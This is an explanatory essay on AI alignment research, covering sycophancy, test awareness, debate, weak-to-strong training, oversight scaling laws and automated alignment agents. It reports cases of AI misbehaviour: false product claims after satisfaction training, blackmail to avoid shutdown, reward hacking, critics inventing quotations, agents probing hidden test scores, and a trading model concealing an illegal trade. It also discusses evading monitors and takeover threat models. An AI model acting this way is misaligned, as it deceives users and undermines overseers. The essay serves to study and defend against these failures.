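A later experiment, in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives clearer evidence of the same thing. It studied an AI shopping assistant whose customers could see a product's price but not its features. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small language model, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after it was trained to satisfy customers.

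| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it hadn't become much more confused about the truth, but had largely stopped reporting it. Another language model classified the assistant's claims and may have made some errors, though hardly enough to explain a rise from 12% to 68%. The bigger limitation is that the training rewarded immediate satisfaction. Customers who could rate the product a month later would have given low ratings for many of these claims, just as a bank learns from a default.

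People don't reliably resist this kind of pressure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which participants trusted models more, and rated them as less biased, when the models agreed with them.

### Does more capability make it worse?

A more capable system can search more widely for answers that win approval, so it should find more that don't deserve it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the strongest version of this argument in its position statement *The Problem* (2024, last updated December 2025). MIRI expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. One of its reasons is that developers can't predict what strategies such a system would find, because they aren't superhuman themselves. A goal that is safe to give a weak system may be dangerous to give a system that can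 pursue it in ways nobody considered.

Hubinger adds a more specific reason. A language model can take on many personas, and training selects the ones that score well. A weak model may score best by imitating the AI characters in fiction, and the bad ones are easy to spot because they do things like resort to blackmail and write down why. A stronger model might score better by acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would. If that persona had bad aims, it could hide them much better. This is a conjecture about systems that nobody has built yet.

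The evidence from 2025 suggests the opposite. Leike says he was getting nervous early that year, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot and most of the leading models would blackmail people to avoid being switched off. Anthropic's models then became much better behaved between May and November, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved, according to his team's automated audits, which he calls very imperfect but the best measure available. He found that simple additions to the training data worked well. Garriga-Alonso writes in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that he too had expected worse, with reinforcement learning producing far more reward hacking than it has. He thinks each release has reduced it, and that models under more training pressure have simply got better at doing what developers intend.

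However, an audit can count only the faults it catches. Suppose overseers catch 80 of an old model's 100 faults and 30 of a new model's 60. The number caught has fallen by more than half, but the number missed has risen from 20 to 30. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2025, when people could still follow what the models did, but a falling count becomes weaker evidence of improvement as systems become harder to follow. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that more capable systems were not becoming steadily better behaved across the industry. It doesn't refute Leike's account of Anthropic's models, because it came six months after his essay and involved another company's agents.

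### Errors that nobody sees

Overseers can't directly correct a fault they don't notice. In Case A, a bank that looked only at its test scores would have kept the postcode rule, because the rule scored well. Overseers may still be able to correct such a fault indirectly, by examining the system's internal workings or by training the system well enough on work they can judge.

Hubinger is hopeful about inspecting a model's internals. He expects a more capable model to get better at pretending to behave well during a test, but sees no clear reason why it should get better at not thinking about the pretense. Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on a model's internal numbers, then rewarded the model for passing it. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%. The model apparently didn't learn to fool the detector, even though the researchers never updated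 the detector during training.

Wen and colleagues had less success with a similar detector. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs from Wen's study. One possible reason is that a model can write a convincing wrong program without representing it as wrong. MIRI objects that detectors may have no separate machinery for bad behaviour to look for, since what looks like power-seeking in one setting is hard work in another. It also warns that rejecting systems for dangerous thoughts can produce systems whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect. Cundy and Gleave's result is evidence that this doesn't always happen.

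Hubinger describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model documents about an invented kind of AI with a list of bad habits, then trained it to show some of those habits. The model picked up the others without any training on them. He hopes that developers could do the same with good qualities, by teaching a model about all of them and training only the ones that are easy to check. Case C shows how this could go wrong, because the model that learned "approve people with salaries" was right about every applicant the bank could check but wrong about the self-employed.

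### Good behaviour in front of the examiner

If inspectors visit the bank's South branch on a date everybody knows and the officers treat applicants fairly that day, the officers may be fair people, or they may be behaving well because they expect the inspection. The inspectors would learn more from a surprise visit.

The same reasoning applies to a system that understands its situation. Suppose overseers initially think there is a 10% chance that a system has a bad goal that it would act on if it thought it could get away with it. Suppose also that a system with a good goal passes every test. The table shows what probability the overseers should still give to a bad goal after the system passes all the tests.

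| A system with the bad goal | Chance that it passes every test | Suspicion after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Can't recognise a test | 5% | 0.6% |
| Recognises most tests | 80% | 8.2% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, passing a test is no evidence at all. MIRI argues that the same would be true of a superintelligence. It compares testing to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. The comparison is too strong for a system that sometimes fails to recognise a test, because a clean record is still some evidence.

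The argument applies even to a system that isn't hostile, because one whose only goal is approval also has a reason to behave better when someone is judging it. But it assumes the system has a goal that its behaviour in the tests would conceal. Most people behave well in front of an examiner because they behave well generally, and overseers should expect a clean record from a well-aligned system too.

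Overseers can also try to make tests harder to recognise. Leike reports that his team found some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. After they removed it, the model was less aware of tests and better behaved. His best guess is that this awareness had a fairly small effect on the progress his team measured. That is reassuring for a model whose awareness people could detect, but a more capable system might make detection harder.

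### A head start from human writing

All of this matters only if the system has a bad goal to begin with, and Garriga-Alonso thinks modern systems mostly won't. They learn what people mean by good and bad from human writing, and he argues that a little further training then pushes them firmly towards the good. He says he is fairly convinced of this, though not fully.

Garriga-Alonso's best example is a simulation in which a language model traded shares on an illegal tip and then hid this from its managers. The managers had put the model under heavy pressure, and he thinks it inferred that they wanted the trade and would rather not be told, though many people took its behaviour as evidence of a deceptive AI. In the same study, instructions that strongly discouraged such behaviour reduced it to nearly zero. If the model had been pursuing its own aim, the instructions should have had less effect.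 He also points out that developers can read much of what models write while they reason, and have never caught one planning to take over the world.

Hubinger accepts much of this, and says that most current models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection and what a typical person would want, he would probably choose Claude. He used to put the chance that learning from text alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%, and now puts it at 1–5%. He worries most about the training that comes afterwards. In early 2024 he put the chance that it leads to such misalignment at 20–25%.

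The worry is that companies will want AI systems that can run a business for years, so they will train them on long tasks that reward acquiring money and influence. Succeeding at such tasks requires steadily pursuing a long-term goal, so enough training may replace the humanlike character a system started with by one built around such a goal. Almost any such goal would give the system a reason to appear aligned during training, because otherwise the developers would change the goal. Once the system appeared aligned, training on results would no longer affect its goal. Hubinger said in 2025 that developers had done little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

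A reader replying to Hubinger's essay argues that a system with such a harmless starting point would need a lot of selection to move away from it, probably more than reinforcement learning will ever apply. Experiments on small models could help show how much training it would take.

MIRI gives the head start much less weight. It argues that a system can pass an ethics test without caring about ethics, just as a tiger can be trained not to bite without sharing its trainer's wish to survive. Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these views. He thinks a system can be safe without human motives, but he would not want to rely on that if the system were smarter than people.

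### How many attempts there will be

If the bank's loan model fails, the bank loses money and trains another. MIRI thinks people will have to get superintelligence right on the first critical try, because a system that takes control from them won't let them correct it. It also thinks many of the relevant problems don't appear in weaker systems, so people can't practise solving them there. However many tests a system has passed while it had no real chance of taking over, it will be in a different situation once it has one.

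The usual objection is that progress is gradual enough to learn from. Leike expects today's models to develop into ones that can do alignment research through a series of small improvements, with safeguards improving alongside them. One reader of *The Problem* suggests that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover look about three times less likely. The figure is a guess, but it rightly focuses the disagreement on how much time we get with such systems. A long period with systems capable enough to show the real problems, but weak enough that we would survive their failures, would be very valuable.

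Gradual progress doesn't remove the danger by itself, because every new system is another chance to fail. If each of ten generations carried a 2% risk of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 82%. People would have to learn enough from each generation to reduce the risk for the next. Hubinger also points out that developers can have only one attempt at a training run even without a sudden jump in capability. Developers now rely on people to review what a model does and adjust its training. Once reviewers can no longer judge the work, developers will have to choose a training method they trust in advance, and he thinks the best evidence for it will come from testing it on models in which researchers have planted faults.

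Leike would avoid much of this difficulty by having people align a system about as good as they are at alignment research, rather than superintelligence itself. Once they have made sure they can trust it, they would let it work out how to align its successors. They can still follow what it does because alignment research is their own field. Garriga-Alonso similarly wants each model to help supervise the next. He calls alignment basically solved for current models, but he accepts that future ones carry some risk and wants researchers to forecast their problems.

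This is a strong answer to the problem of the eight-year-old, because the child never has to hire anyone much older than itself. Its weakness is that a subtle mistake in one generation's research could pass to the next without anyone outside the chain of successors being able to see it. Hubinger calls it a very good plan but doubts that people can leave the hard problems to it. They may have to solve some of those problems before they can trust the first automated researcher, and companies in a race may not give it enough time. Leike also worries about time, because AI systems have started to speed up AI research. MIRI considers it unsound to plan on using unaligned systems to align others, and thinks a good outcome probably requires delaying superintelligence for a long time, perhaps for several generations of researchers.

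The risk also depends on what people do about it. According to Transformer, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, and that it would probably be lower if the world tried very hard.

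## Experiments in overseeing a more capable system

Researchers can test today, without a superhuman system, whether weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems. They ask a weak judge to assess a stronger model on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge, like a real overseer, does not. They then count the judge's mistakes. These experiments mainly test how far help can extend an overseer's competence, which is a disputed step in the argument that alignment gets harder as systems improve.

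### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and the researchers assigned one to each debater. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, and they read each other's arguments between rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. After the last round, the judge read the whole exchange and picked an answer.

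For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments each time and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because the debater arguing for the right answer gained more from the extra skill.

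The debaters in this study had more information than the judge but not necessarily more ability, and the judge could trust the marked quotations. A bank auditor in the same position couldn't open the loan files but could hear two models quote verified lines from them. The auditors of the credit market plan have a harder problem, because they can read every page and still can't tell whether the plan is good.

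*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to that problem by withholding only the verdict from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows the share of problems each model could solve alone, and how much better the judge did with a critic than with the proposer alone. The last column uses a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

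| Debaters | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate doesn't always help, even when the debater solves more problems than its judge. Qwen3.5-35B had a bigger lead over its judge than Qwen3.5-122B did, but its criticism didn't help. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling them apart, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's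 opinion to summarise. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

Where debate worked, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique would be almost as good and use less compute. A weak judge may do better when the models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. This beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but slightly underperformed it with two stronger judges.

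A clever model might exploit the opinions people bring to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and recruited human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, whereas with a single consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

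This is a smaller success than it sounds, because the debate group happened to start well below 50%, so people who gave up their opinions and guessed would also have improved. An accuracy of 57.6% on questions with two possible answers is still a poor basis for approving anything important. But debate also beat consultancy in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). In that experiment, a consultant who argued against the judge's belief reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 52.6% among judges who had started with the mainstream scientific view.

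Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they used AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than it had with human judges.

### Training a model through debate

The debaters stayed the same in all of these experiments. Training puts more pressure on the judge, because the model keeps adjusting to whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with hard mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

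One copy of the model writes a solution, and another copy criticises it. A smaller model, which never changes, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the copy that wrote it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The same network learns both roles. The researchers know the correct answers but use them only to measure the results.

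| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers in place of the judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, as in the overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues. By 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained remarks presented as the judge's own. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so preventing the decline matters more than gaining two extra points of accuracy.

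The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. That limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the writer reply partly repaired the damage. Kenton and colleagues think that, without limits on the players, debate training would by default produce models that exploit the judge. They also warn that persuasive nonsense may be much harder to detect in tasks that, unlike mathematics, lack definite answers.

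### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate tries to improve the overseer's judgement. Weak-to-strong training accepts that the overseer will make mistakes and tests whether a stronger model can learn the right lesson anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard procedure at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some errors. Next they trained a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered:

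$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%. A student that only matched its teacher would recover none of the gap between 60% and 80%. This student gained 12 of the possible 20 points, so it recovered 60% of the gap.

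When researchers trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when they changed the loss to reward confidence in its own predictions, which made it easier for GPT-4 to depart from the weaker model's labels. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that a reward model has to learn.

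A student can outperform its teacher because it may already understand the task and only need the labels to show it which of its abilities to use. But the labels also contain the teacher's mistakes, and the example of the invented bank shows when the student will learn them. In Case A, the officers were the weak teachers. They were right about repayment for 70% of applicants, and the ceiling was 100%. The table shows how much of that gap three possible students would recover.

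| What the student learned | Right about repayment | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Approve clean records, with no clue to the district | 100% | 100% |
| Copy the officers exactly | 70% | 0% |
| Approve North, refuse South | 50% | −67% |

All three learned from the same labels, but only the first lacked the columns it needed to reproduce the officers' prejudice.

Burns and colleagues see a similar danger in future models, which will probably understand human behaviour very well, including human mistakes, and so may imitate their overseers more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal of good human work on tasks like these. No such examples would exist for a superhuman ability, so weak labels might not bring it out as easily.

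Newer studies suggest that the method is fragile. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tried it on pictures that differed from those the teacher had learned from, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tested a different version of the method and found that a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. This is discouraging for overseers who expect the gap between themselves and the systems they oversee to widen.

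A weak overseer may be able to help more by criticising a stronger system's work than by providing labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model learns from a weak model's criticism of its work. Someone who couldn't write a bank's lending policy, or say whether a policy was right overall, might still notice that it never mentions the self-employed.

### How quickly oversight fails as the gap grows

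Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change with the difference in capability. They had many language models play four games against one another, sometimes as the overseer and sometimes as the system trying to get past it. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If one player's rating in a game is 400 points below the other's, its chance of winning is

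$$\frac{1}{1+10^{400/400}} = \frac{1}{11}$$

or about 9%. The researchers then estimated how skill in each role depends on a model's general ability, for which they used its Elo score on a public chatbot leaderboard. The table gives the estimated success of oversight when the system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
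|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is the least impressive of the four, because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time. Success fell further in the other games as the gap widened.

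These estimates already allow for overseeing in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This resembles Leike's plan for handing alignment research to successive models. Every stage must succeed, so adding stages helps only if each becomes much easier. If an overseer has a 30% chance of successfully overseeing a far stronger system, using two smaller steps with a 60% chance each raises the overall chance to 36%, but two steps with a 50% chance each lower it to 25%. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game, and the success rates were still low.

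A wider gap hurt overseers for different reasons in different games. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than reviewers, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. Those flaws were no harder to spot than a weaker model's. *FormalJudge* (2026) found a more worrying pattern in other kinds of deception, where larger models fooled AI judges more often because they wrote more convincing fake files and reasoning. In the three games other than Backdoor Code, general ability helped overseers more than their opponents, so oversight should get easier if both sides improve by the same amount.

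The numbers are more useful for comparing games than for predicting what will happen with a superhuman system. Researchers told the models to deceive, and the wargame only described an escape. The calculation for several stages assumes that a mistake at one stage doesn't affect the next, which would be false if a successor were trained on its overseer's mistakes.

### AI agents that do alignment research

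The largest reported gain in weak-to-strong training came from AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents using agents this way as a means for models to help align their successors. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Their best result recovered 23% of the gap between a very small model and a larger one. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. The agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

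The agents could check their score without limit, so the test was no longer properly held out. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

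The agents' best method also worked for mathematics and coding, which is good evidence that they had made a real discovery. Another method worked for mathematics but not for coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out enough of what the model knew.

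A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents a broader job. It covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), reward hacking and social bias. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a small language model. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

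The score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing one version of a fault and ignoring another. The researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents, much as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend holding out requirements.

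The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better in almost all of the longer conversations that an automated auditor used to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise.

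For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. For deception, Anthropic says, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply promising methods in quantities people can't match, and that people can then refine them.

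This is strong evidence that AI agents can speed up work on faults that people know how to measure, but much weaker evidence that they could align a system smarter than its overseers, because the benchmarks already defined better behaviour. In Case A, such agents would find a good way to predict repayment only if somebody gave them a test of how well each method predicted it.

### Who checks the checkers?

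Much of the research that developers would like to automate has no such test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents' mistakes in this work would be harder to catch than human ones. Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents built on similar models may also share blind spots. A safety assessment that combines many results with undetected mistakes could look much more certain than it should.

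Carro and colleagues tested how AI judges behave in groups. They instructed some judges to start with a true belief and others with a false one, showed them a debate, and then let them discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time, and discussion didn't help. When the seven judges came from a mixture of five models, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

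Variety among the judges mattered, but increasing their number from three to seven made no clear difference. The mixed panels also had varied personal descriptions in their prompts, so the choice of models may not explain the whole effect. Five models from three companies could still share errors learned from the same public text.

People can provide a more independent check, but only if they can follow what the models are doing. One way is to read a model's written reasoning. However, Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models.

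Formal verification, in which a program checks whether precise logical conditions hold, doesn't require anyone to find an argument convincing. *FormalJudge* combined it with language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Even the smallest model, used as a judge, detected deception by the largest far more accurately than any ordinary AI judge, and the advantage grew as the deceiving model got larger. Someone still has to choose the conditions, as with the fairness constraint that Dwork and colleagues proposed, and nobody knows how to write a condition for the long-term effects of a reorganised credit market.
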